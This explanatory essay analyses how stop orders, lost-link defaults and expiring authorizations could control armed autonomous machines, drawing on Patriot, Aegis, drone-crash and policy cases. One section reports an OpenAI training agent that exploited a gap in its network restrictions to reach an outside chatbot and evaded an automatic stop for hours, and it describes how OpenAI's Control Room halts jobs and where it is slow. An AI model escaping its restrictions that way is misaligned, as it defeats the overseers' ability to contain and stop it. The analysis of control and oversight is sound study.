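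The third possibility is an independent safety office, modelled on the range safety officer. It would have its own staff and link to the machines, and the government could not dismiss its head without the legislature's consent. Operators, allies, suppliers and monitors would report dangers to it. The office could pause any unit for an hour, after which the commander could resume unless a court or a committee of the legislature extended the pause. The army could act on a supplier's warning without giving the supplier the power to stop the machines, and the people watching for danger would not depend on the mission for promotion. But commanders would have to share control of their battles with officials who might understand the fighting poorly. The office would also be an obvious target for an enemy or a plotter.

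A democracy whose forces mostly fight abroad would probably give up the least by having separate rules for operations at home and abroad. South Korea has a harder choice because its capital is about 50 kilometres from the border, and drones that could be used to surround its parliament might be needed the same night to resist an invasion.

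## How a stop order reaches the machines and takes effect

Whoever orders a stop, the force keeps attacking until the order takes effect. The number of attacks it makes in the meantime is easy to estimate:

*A* = *R* × *D*

*R* is the rate at which the whole force attacks, and *D* is the total delay from the moment the force should have stopped until it does. If 200 machines each attack once every ten minutes, the force makes 20 attacks a minute, so a three-minute delay allows 60 attacks.

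The reason for stopping determines how many of the 60 attacks matter. After a truce, all of them are violations. If a fault is sending one attack in ten to the wrong target, about six are mistakes. The formula also assumes a steady rate of attack, but one-way drones destroy themselves when they attack, so 200 of them can make at most 200 attacks, however late the order comes.

### How three minutes can pass

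The times below are invented, but they add up to three minutes without anybody being especially slow.

| Step | Time | Attacks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | 60 seconds | 20 |
| Deciding to stop | 60 seconds | 20 |
| Authenticating and sending the order | 6 seconds | 2 |
| Relaying it through the swarm | 48 seconds | 16 |
| Breaking off the attack | 6 seconds | 2 |

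Many machines in a swarm may be out of range of the commander's transmitter and hear the order only from a neighbour, and each relay takes time. Suppose the swarm is strung out along a front, the order enters at one end, and the average machine is 12 relays away. If the machines listen only at intervals, to save power and avoid detection, each relay might add four seconds. The order would then take 48 seconds to reach the average machine and 96 seconds to reach the farthest, 24 relays away. Sending the order to the middle of the line instead would halve these times and prevent about eight attacks.

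A faster transmitter could prevent at most two attacks, whereas halving the time spent noticing and deciding would prevent 20. Engineers can specify a radio's delay, as rocket ranges do when they set it at a quarter of a second, but it's much harder to specify how quickly a tired officer will realise that something is wrong.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

AI companies have begun to publish how long they take to stop their own software. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about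 two and a half hours after the alert.

In November the company described a central system for stopping such jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job calls the model, the computer running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the computers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

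At 20 attacks a minute, 35 seconds would allow about 12 attacks. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop. If Control Room had been working in September and somebody had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would still have been online for over 15 minutes, including 12 minutes before any alert. Stopping the model's output also doesn't undo what it has already done, so if the software had already sent a drone its target, the drone could still attack it.

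Control Room's method suits a force whose targeting software runs on a few central computers. A drone that carries its own software doesn't need to send them requests for permission. Control Room also blocks all requests if it breaks down. That is sensible for research, but in an armed force it would give an enemy a good reason to attack Control Room.

### Points of no return

Even machines that obey a stop order at once may have weapons in the air that nobody can stop. If an attack cannot be called off in the last 30 seconds before impact, a force making 20 attacks a minute will still hit ten targets after all its machines have obeyed.

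Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, can sometimes be stopped very late in an attack. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator abandon a dive and pick another target. The feature works only if the radio link holds and the operator reacts quickly. At 160 kilometres an hour, a munition covers about 45 metres a second. If the operator, radio and controls together take two seconds to respond, the last chance to abandon the dive comes about 90 metres from the target.

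A cruise missile gives its commander more time. The US Navy can redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk in flight, by satellite, to another target or to new coordinates. At roughly 880 kilometres an hour, a flight of 1,000 kilometres takes over an hour, long enough for a government to reverse its decision. The missile can't land, so someone must already have chosen a harmless place for it to come down.

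Many homing missiles cannot be stopped after launch. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the American defence think tank CNAS, describes how these "fire-and-forget" weapons complete an attack by themselves once a human has fired them. The heat-seeking Sidewinder, which fighters have carried since the 1950s, is an example. An air defence missile guided from the ground may be easier to stop, which is why the "hold fire" order covers missiles already in flight.

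The CBU-105, a guided bomb that American aircraft dropped in Iraq in 2003, passes a second threshold as it falls, when it releases 40 small weapons over an area of about 460 by 150 metres. Each can find and attack its own armoured vehicle. There are then 40 weapons to stop instead of one, and nobody can call any of them back.

The last chance to stop a mine can come months before it attacks. CAPTOR, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. Once active, it released the torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. CNAS considers the danger of a mistaken attack extremely low, since the mine did not target surface ships and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. That is a reasonable assessment of mistaken attacks, but these safeguards would not have protected a Soviet submarine passing over the mine an hour after a ceasefire.

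Designers can often move the point of no return later, though this has drawbacks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel about 110 kilometres and search 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but defence leaders feared that it would attack the wrong targets, especially on long searches over large areas. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

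### The Patriot shootdowns

Crews of the Patriot air defence system had a way to intervene, but the system still killed three allied airmen in two incidents in 2003. Official inquiries show that its supervisors failed in a different way each time.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what went wrong. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's signal, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler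 identification signal. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

The battery's crew fired the missile themselves. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found they had followed the rules of engagement.

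The US Navy F/A-18 was lost on 2 April through a different kind of failure, in which an order to make the launchers ready caused the Patriot system to fire. The officer who gave the order had the authority and the time to prevent the launch. According to a history of the Patriot quoted by ARI, an American AI policy group, he either did not know that the order would cause the system to fire or forgot in the heat of the moment.

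A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found the Patriot system poorly matched to the war in Iraq. Its largely automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But that means two of the eleven engagements were wrong, a rate of 18 per cent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

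An operator could rarely have corrected this simply by being more sceptical of the computer. Suppose a crew knew only that 18 per cent of such engagements were mistakes. Holding fire would then be better only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than about 4.5 times as harmful as letting a missile through. A crew defending a crowded base might reasonably fire every time. To do better, the crew needed information about the particular aircraft, such as a working identification signal or a call from headquarters, and enough time to use it. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

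### The fire-inhibit switch on Aegis ships

American warships with the Aegis combat system have a simpler barrier, a fire-inhibit switch. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). Before a fight, the crew programs which threats Aegis should engage and how much it may do by itself. In its most automatic mode, Aegis can fire without further human action. But the switch overrides the mode. When it is at red, the ship's missiles cannot launch until the crew turns it to green.

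The switch acts on the launch itself, so it should work even if the crew has misunderstood the software or programmed it badly. The radar keeps tracking. A similar switch might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown, if the order to ready the launchers had not also released the switch.

The ability to stop a weapon can't protect against a crew that wants to fire. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its officers mistook it for an attacking fighter. CNAS attributes the mistake to commanders overloaded by simultaneous threats from aircraft and gunboats, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. This complicates the usual case for human control, because a person who can stop the machine helps only when his assessment of the situation is more accurate than the machine's, and in a fast battle it may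 be less accurate.

### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress guarantee humans at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, suggesting that people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds.

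Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range, as the proposal admits. Its treatment of the Patriot is less convincing. It says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, citing CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. The inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more accurate. If so, the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired. The proposal's exemption would presumably also cover a Patriot defending itself against an incoming missile.

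The rule would be more useful for attack drones, which can usually wait five seconds without much harm. It would also limit how many machines one person could supervise. At 20 attacks a minute, five seconds for each adds up to 100 seconds of attention every minute, so the force of 200 machines would need at least two people doing nothing else. It would really need several more, because attacks bunch together and people tire.

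If the machine attacks when the operator does nothing for five seconds, an operator who has looked away has approved the attack by default. If it waits instead, every attack needs a human decision, which gives better protection but makes the drone useless once it loses contact. ARI acknowledges that time is not enough without good training and displays. The Tornado case supports this, and suggests that armies should put as much effort into training and displays as into giving operators time to decide.

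### Stops that trigger automatically

Software can avoid human delay by stopping the force when its behaviour looks wrong. The simplest trigger is the rate of attack. Suppose attacks occur independently at an average of 20 a minute. If a monitor stops the force whenever it counts at least 30 attacks in a minute, chance alone will cause a false stop about every 46 minutes. Raising the threshold to 40 reduces false stops to about one every 13 days of continuous fighting.

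If a fault doubled the force's rate to 40 attacks a minute, a three-minute human delay would allow 120 attacks. An automatic monitor with the higher limit has roughly an even chance of detecting the fault in the first minute. If it did, sending and relaying the order and breaking off the attacks would take another minute, so the force would make about 80 attacks. Putting a limit on each machine would remove the relay, because a drone allowed no more than two attacks in ten minutes can enforce that limit itself.

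These figures understate how often false stops would happen in a real war, because attacks do not occur independently. When an enemy column appears, many drones attack at once, and the monitor might stop them just when their own side needs them most. Someone therefore has to raise the limit for a planned assault and remember to lower it afterward.

A rate trigger also misses a force that attacks the wrong targets at the usual speed. A monitor could catch some of these cases by pausing the machines if they repeatedly hit the same building, if several of them classify a target differently, or if they report tanks where reconnaissance has found none. The two Patriot shootdowns would probably have escaped most such rules, since each was a single engagement that the system registered as normal. For errors like these, a better identification signal is more useful than a monitor.

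Automatic stops also need testing under realistic conditions. In September, OpenAI expected its training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and the company lost more than two hours. An army should plan for a human to take over within minutes if the automatic stop fails, and should measure how long that takes.

### Safe states for different machines

Once the order arrives, the machine has to stop without causing an accident. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. In a factory, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power might move again. The best choice for military machines varies.

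| Machine | Category 0: cut power at once | Category 1: stop under control, then cut power | Category 2: stop and keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Falls with its warhead | Lands on empty ground and disarms | Hovers until its battery runs low |
| Winged drone | Glides or crashes | Flies home and lands | Circles until its fuel runs low |
| Boat | Drifts, perhaps into other ships or enemy hands | Leaves the shipping lane and anchors | Holds its position with lights and radio on |
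| Ground vehicle | Usually stops safely, except on a slope | Pulls off the road, brakes and switches off | Stands still but keeps watching |
| Air defence battery | Stops defending and may lose control of missiles in flight | Deals with missiles in flight, then shuts down | Locks its launchers but keeps tracking |

Designers can choose a different category for the weapon than for the vehicle that carries it. A stop order can cut power to a drone's firing circuit at once while its motors keep running, much as the Aegis switch blocks the launchers and leaves the radar on. This should probably be the normal arrangement for anything that flies or defends, because it ends the attacks as quickly as possible and lets the commander decide where the machine should go.

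Cutting power to the motor of a ground vehicle carrying a bomb without disarming the warhead would leave something much like a roadside mine. A boat's safe state depends on its position. Drifting for an hour may be harmless in open sea but disastrous near a harbour entrance or an oil terminal.

Keeping the power on is also only a temporary solution for aircraft. A quadcopter with a 30-minute battery that needs 12 minutes to reach its target area must start back by the eighteenth minute, so it can circle for at most six minutes. If the commander hasn't decided by then whether to resume the attack, the drone needs a category 1 stop. If it has already used those six minutes searching for a target, it has to turn back as soon as the order arrives. After the eighteenth minute it can no longer get home, so its safe state has to be a nearby landing site that someone has checked is empty.

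## What an armed machine does when it loses contact

A stop order cannot reach a machine that has lost contact, so what the machine does next depends on the default behaviour somebody chose before it set out. This default matters often because links are fragile. A 2014 Washington Post investigation, quoted by Gizmodo, found that links had failed or faltered in more than a quarter of the worst American military drone crashes. In September 2017, a Predator drone disappeared after its satellite link broke, and investigators could not determine the cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*.

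### How a machine detects a lost link

A lack of orders is weak evidence that the link has failed, because a commander may have none to give. The control station therefore sends a short message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. A timer on the machine restarts whenever one arrives. If the timer passes a set limit, the machine treats the link as lost and begins its default behaviour. The heartbeats need authentication, because an enemy could otherwise send false ones and keep the default behaviour from starting.

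Raising the limit on missed heartbeats reduces false alarms but delays the machine's response to a real loss of contact. Suppose the station sends a heartbeat every second and one in ten fails to arrive, independently of the others. A machine that declares a lost link after three misses in a row will do so about three times an hour by chance alone (3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 3.2). A limit of ten would practically eliminate these false alarms. But among tall buildings, where perhaps half the heartbeats fail, a limit of ten would still produce nearly two an hour. A limit of 30 would practically eliminate those too, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover more than 800 metres before it reacted.

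Contact can also fail in only one direction. On 20 April 2009, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed after losing its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to its crew, according to the U.S. Air Force (2009). After such a failure, a stop order might still reach the machine, but nobody could confirm that it had worked. The machine's timer would not run out, because heartbeat signals would still be arriving.

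A timer cannot distinguish between contact lost because of a jammer, a hill, a broken antenna or the death of the commander. The machine has to respond to all of them in the same way unless other sensors help indicate the cause.

### Waiting, returning and landing

The mildest default is to wait, by hovering, circling or drifting, until contact returns. The machine can then resume its mission immediately. But while it waits, it uses fuel and stays in roughly one place, so an enemy can jam it to make it easier to hit.

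In August 2025 a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left two dozen US Navy drone boats bobbing off the California coast for almost an hour (Jeans 2026, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*). A single fault cut off all 24 boats because they shared one network. Boats with independent links would rarely have lost contact at the same time. The Navy had some warning, since a safety report after tests in April 2025 found that Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection when many boats and drones used it at once, according to Air Force Times.

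A machine that stops and waits may also become an obstacle. In another Navy test, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and a second one hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans attributes the accident to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software that steered them. The radio link may therefore have been working, but boats that stopped in a busy channel after losing their link would create the same danger.

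A machine that returns home may regain contact on the way, and its owner may get it back. But it needs working navigation and a safe route. An enemy who can trigger a return by jamming can force drones out of the area, and might follow them back to the people who launched them.

Aircraft have also failed to return to base after losing contact. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in Maryland when operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. Its software should have brought it back, but it flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The operators switched to another control station and regained control after about 20 minutes, when the helicopter was about 64 kilometres from the city (CBS News, *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*).

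The Navy blamed a software anomaly and pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours. Those hours were weak evidence about this fault, because the software that handles a lost link runs only when the link is lost. To learn whether its drones will return after losing contact, a military has to cut their links deliberately, many times and in different places.

In the most serious case, on 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, drawing on Pentagon documents released by WikiLeaks, reports that an F-15E fighter destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile. The controllers regained the link at the last minute and steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper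 crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no injuries to civilians, but does not explain why the aircraft stayed on course.

Until the link came back, the only way to stop the machine was to shoot it down. This worked because the machine was a single large, slow aircraft and a fighter was within reach. No air force could do the same to several hundred small drones scattered over a city.

Landing or stopping on the spot ends the danger sooner than flying home. Stopping suits ground vehicles, but an aircraft may come down on a road or a roof with a live warhead. It may also come down among enemy forces, who could then copy or reuse the intact weapon.

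### Self-disabling machines

To keep a machine out of enemy hands, its designers can have it disarm its warhead, erase its software or destroy itself when it loses its link. This is the most final default, and it makes every interruption expensive. The boats in the Starlink test were of a type that can cost up to a few million dollars each. If the Navy had set them to sink themselves after half an hour without contact, it would have lost all 24 to a fault that no enemy had caused. An enemy with a good jammer could cause the same loss deliberately.

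Self-disabling equipment also sits unused until it is needed, so faults in it can go unnoticed. On 28 October 2015 an unarmed US Army airship about 73 metres long broke away from its mooring in Maryland. It was part of JLENS, a $2.7 billion radar system for detecting cruise missiles. According to *The Pentagon's Rampaging Surveillance Blimp Will Fly Again* (Dillow, 2016), a pressure sensor had failed, the airship lost its shape and turned across the wind, and the strain broke its tether.

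An automatic device should then have deflated the airship within a couple of miles, but nobody had installed the device's batteries. The airship dragged its tether for about 260 kilometres through Maryland and Pennsylvania, cutting power to some 30,000 homes. NORAD's *Recovery Operations for JLENS Aerostat* (2015) records that the airship broke loose at about noon and came down at about 4 p.m.

The tether restrained the airship and was, in effect, its link to the ground. The designers had foreseen that it might break. Checking the batteries before launch would have prevented most of the damage. For an armed drone, the check should cover everything the default behaviour depends on, including the navigation equipment and the circuit that disarms the warhead.

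### Machines that keep attacking

A drone can also finish the attack its operator assigned. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600 loitering munition could pursue a target the operator had selected even after losing the data link. This lets the attack continue through its last seconds, when the drone is low and the signal is weakest, but the operator can no longer abort if a bus drives up beside the target. Jamming such a drone gives an enemy little protection and may prevent the operator from correcting a mistake.

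The danger depends on how long the drone flies without contact. If it loses its link 1,000 metres from the target and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, nobody can abort the attack during the last 36 seconds. If it loses the link ten minutes earlier, the street around the target may look entirely different by the time the drone arrives.

The least restrictive default is to keep choosing new targets. A force that does this keeps its full strength under jamming, and its enemy can't win simply by attacking the radio link. But nobody can correct a wrong choice or order the machines to stop for a truce. An enemy might exploit this by jamming the drones as they approach a crowded place and then publicising the deaths.

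Weapons that can attack without an operator have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, could find and attack radar transmitters on its own. Its targeting decision was fairly narrow because a radar gives off a distinctive signal. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, appeared in February 2025 and can reportedly use AI to recognise and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Losing contact may not change what a drone of this kind does, because it can carry out the whole mission alone.

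It can be hard to tell afterwards which default a weapon followed. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, where Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human carries out the drone's precision strikes.

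### The sentence missing from the 2023 directive

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon aboard an unmanned platform would not select and attack other targets by itself. The department left this sentence out when it rewrote the directive in January 2023.

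No official explanation for the deletion seems to be public. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the policy, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Scharre (2023) annotated the new text paragraph by paragraph in *Noteworthy*, covering only the changes he thought most significant, and did not include this deletion. Human Rights Watch reports that an unnamed official explained why the revision dropped the word "control" in several places, citing technical accuracy and confusion about how control differs from judgment, but the deleted sentence did not contain that word.

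The drafters may have considered the old sentence redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. The new text exempts such weapons from senior review only if they have no intended autonomous mode, which, as Scharre notes, clarifies that any weapon with one needs a review. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so three senior officials would normally have to approve it. The 2012 directive also allowed senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, so the old sentence was never a complete ban.

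Even so, the deletion probably weakens the protection against accidents. The old sentence required weapons to be designed so that they could not choose new targets after losing contact. If a weapon is not meant to choose new targets but might do so through a fault, the only protection in the 2023 text is its general rule on minimising failures, which allows for some failures.

It is also hard to know how much protection the senior review gives. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the review to particular weapons.

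Another change in 2023 may matter more for defensive weapons. Under the 2012 directive, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon could skip the senior review only if people were located with it. Scharre points out that those people could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops this condition, so an automatic gun on an uncrewed boat can skip the review too. If that boat loses its link, nobody is aboard to shut the gun down.

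The definition of a supervised weapon may still limit such a gun, because it requires an override that works even after a failure, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a supervised weapon with nobody nearby must hold fire once it loses contact, because its operators can no longer intervene. This requirement is not explicit in the directive, and the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would be a good opportunity to make it so.

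The rule that a weapon must complete its attacks within an intended period and area also remains, though the 2012 version mentioned only the period. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on both. A machine that loses its link can still apply these limits by itself, unless the enemy has also falsified its navigation.

According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon recorded every lost link there, including the harmless ones, it could calculate how often each default works. Accident reports can't provide that figure because they leave out the flights that returned safely.

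### The jamming dilemma

An enemy can win the fight by jamming the link if the machines disarm when they lose contact, but leaving them armed means they keep fighting after their commanders can no longer call them off.

| After a lost link, the machine | If the commander would want it to fight on | If the commander would want it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disarms | False stop: the jammer takes the machine out of the battle | The machine stops, although no order reached it |
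| Keeps attacking | The jammer achieves little | Missed stop: nobody can call the machine back |

Suppose a force loses contact 100 times in a month, and its commander would have wanted to stop it on five of those occasions. Disarming every time contact is lost prevents five missed stops and causes 95 false ones. Disarming is therefore the less harmful default only if a missed stop is more than 19 times as harmful as a false one. A missed stop could easily be that harmful on a quiet border, where one unwanted attack might start a war.

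Once the enemy discovers that jamming disarms the machines, however, it will jam them more often. If it does so another 900 times, always when the commander has good reason to keep fighting, the default will cause 995 false stops for every five missed stops it prevents. A missed stop would then have to be 199 times as harmful as a false one to justify the same default. Each false stop would also do more harm, because the enemy would choose when it happened. A rule that worked well in peacetime may therefore fail within days of the first battle.

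One compromise is to let machines finish the attacks a human has already approved but start no others. If 20 of 200 drones have approved targets when jamming begins, 20 attacks go ahead and 180 drones hold fire. This is much safer for civilians than 200 drones selecting their own targets, but the enemy has still stopped nine-tenths of the force from attacking.

More links would reduce both kinds of error. If a drone has three ways of receiving orders, each unavailable 10 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, it will be out of contact only 0.1 per cent of the time. A radio, a satellite terminal and a relay through neighbouring drones might come close to this in peacetime. But an enemy would try to jam all three at once, though this takes more equipment and makes its jammers easier to find. Extra links also add weight and cost, and cheap drones may not be able to carry them.

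The right default also depends on the mission. An air defence battery with its crew beside it can safely keep firing after it loses contact with headquarters, because the crew can switch it off by hand. A drone hunting for vehicles near a town should probably hold fire after a few seconds without contact and turn back after a few minutes. A drone covering a retreat might keep firing, but only within the strip of land its own side has just left and only until its authorization expires. Commanders would need to choose the setting before each launch and keep it secret, because an enemy who knows it can plan around it. Nuclear planners have long faced a similar question about submarines that receive no messages from home.

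### Onboard targeting and fibre-optic cables in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed both armies towards drones that need less contact with their operators. Jammers are common near the front, and a small drone often loses its signal even without them. Over perfectly flat ground, an operator's antenna two metres high loses its direct line to a drone 20 kilometres away once the drone drops below about 12 metres. Trees and buildings cut the signal much earlier. The link therefore tends to fail during the final approach, when the operator needs it most.

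Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that onboard guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. By that estimate, an army without onboard guidance needs roughly five times as many drones for the same number of hits. Few commanders would give up that advantage to keep the power to abort.

Much of this guidance only finishes an attack that a human has begun, as in Operation Spiderweb, but the type of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia picks out the final target itself. A drone whose camera and computer can follow a truck that a human has chosen may need only new software to choose the truck on its own, and jamming gives both sides a reason to write that software.

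Some weapons have stayed under remote control. Ukraine's sea drones have neutralised much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and Jeans reported in August 2025 that they were still primarily remote-controlled. On land, both armies have turned to fibre-optic drones, which Russia began using in 2024. Each drone unwinds a spool of very thin glass fibre as it flies. The fibre carries pictures to the operator and commands back to the drone as pulses of light.

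Radio jamming cannot affect a drone's fibre-optic cable, and the drone emits no radio signal that would reveal its position. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to the warhead or the battery, and the fibre can snag on trees or break. Ranges of 10 to 20 kilometres are common.

A good fibre-optic cable is better than almost any radio link for stopping a drone. The operator can see the target until the last moment and turn the drone away. A command takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 20 kilometres of fibre, so the operator's reactions account for most of the delay. An enemy would have to reach the cable or the control station to send a false order. The drone usually can't rewind the fibre and fly home, though, so the operator still needs an empty place to put it down.

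The power to stop a fibre-optic drone belongs to its operator, so a commander who wants to stop a thousand of them has to reach a thousand operators, often by the same radios and telephones that the enemy is trying to disrupt. If an operator is killed, the control station may go on sending heartbeat signals, so the drone's timer should also check for signs that a human is at the controls.

A fibre-optic drone also needs a default action for when its cable breaks. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, and lists wire-guided ones as an example, so it probably exempts a fibre-optic drone that a human flies all the way to the target. But if the drone starts selecting its own targets when the cable breaks, it should count as an autonomous weapon.

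Fibre control also requires a human operator for every cable, a requirement that automation is supposed to remove. An army short of soldiers will be tempted to let software fly the drones instead. The cable could still carry a stop order, but there might be nobody watching the screen to see that one was needed.

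## Authority to use force that expires unless renewed

Under an expiring authorization, a machine may use force until a set time and may continue after that only if someone renews the permission. Whoever wants it to keep fighting must therefore get a message through to it, whereas normally that burden falls on whoever wants it to stop. The machine halts if the commander is dead, the radio is jammed or an officer decides not to renew.

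Directive 3000.09 comes close to making authority to use force expire unless renewed, because it requires a weapon to finish its engagements within an intended period and area. But it sets no upper limit on that period, so a commander could grant a week at launch.

### What the machine has to carry

The machine needs a signed permission that names an area, the types of target it may attack and an end time. It also needs a trusted clock, a way to receive and check renewals, and a programmed response to expiry, such as locking its weapon and flying home.

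Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose much of this as part of a larger legal scheme for AI. A planner writes a mission order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a chip in the aircraft can apply. The officer who approves the plan signs it electronically and is recorded as the person who set its limits. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in mountains, where they expect the link to drop. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the rules, with or without a link, and the drone's authority lapses at the limits in the plan. If a commander withdraws the authority early while the link is down, the withdrawal reaches the drone only when contact returns. They leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

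### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, worked out how expiring permissions could manage workstations' copies of files from a central server. A copy is faster to use but goes out of date when somebody changes the original. The server gives each workstation a lease, which guarantees that nobody will change the file without that workstation's approval for a short period, such as ten seconds. Until the lease ends, the workstation can use its copy without asking. If somebody wants to change the file and the server can't reach the workstation, the server waits for the lease to end and then makes the change. It can do this without finding out whether the machine has crashed or a cable has broken.

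A commander who has lost contact with a drone is in the same position as the server. Once the drone's authority to attack has expired, she can conclude that it has stopped attacking, provided its clock and software work. With an ordinary stop order, she can't conclude this unless the drone replies.

Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut checking messages to a tenth of what they would be if workstations checked every time they read a file. The server's total load would be only 4.5 per cent higher than with a lease that never expired. They contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect used endless leases and relied on the server to announce changes. When an announcement failed to arrive, a workstation could go on using outdated data for up to ten minutes. A force that relies only on recall orders could likewise go on acting on withdrawn authority if an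 order failed to arrive.

A server that restarts after a crash may have lost its record of the leases it granted, so it waits for the longest term it ever allows. An officer who takes over from a destroyed headquarters would likewise have to wait out the longest permission, which is a good reason to cap the length of permissions. For files that everyone uses, the server can broadcast one extension to all the workstations at regular intervals, leaving out any file it needs to change. A commander could renew a whole force's permissions this way and stop one unit by omitting it, without sending that unit anything.

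Leases protect against crashes and lost messages, but not against machines that lie, so an enemy who can forge renewals defeats them.

### Choosing the term

Suppose outages last 30 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, so an outage that has already lasted a long time is no more likely to end soon than one that has just begun. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/30). If an outage begins just after a renewal, a two-hour permission lapses in about 1.8 per cent of cases and a 30-minute permission in about 37 per cent.

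A longer term also means that a drone out of contact can fight on for longer after its commander has withdrawn permission.

| Term | Outages that outlast it | Longest a drone can fight on | Average time it fights on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72% | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 14% | 1 hour | 18 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 2 hours | 27 minutes |
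| 4 hours | 0.03% | 4 hours | 30 minutes |

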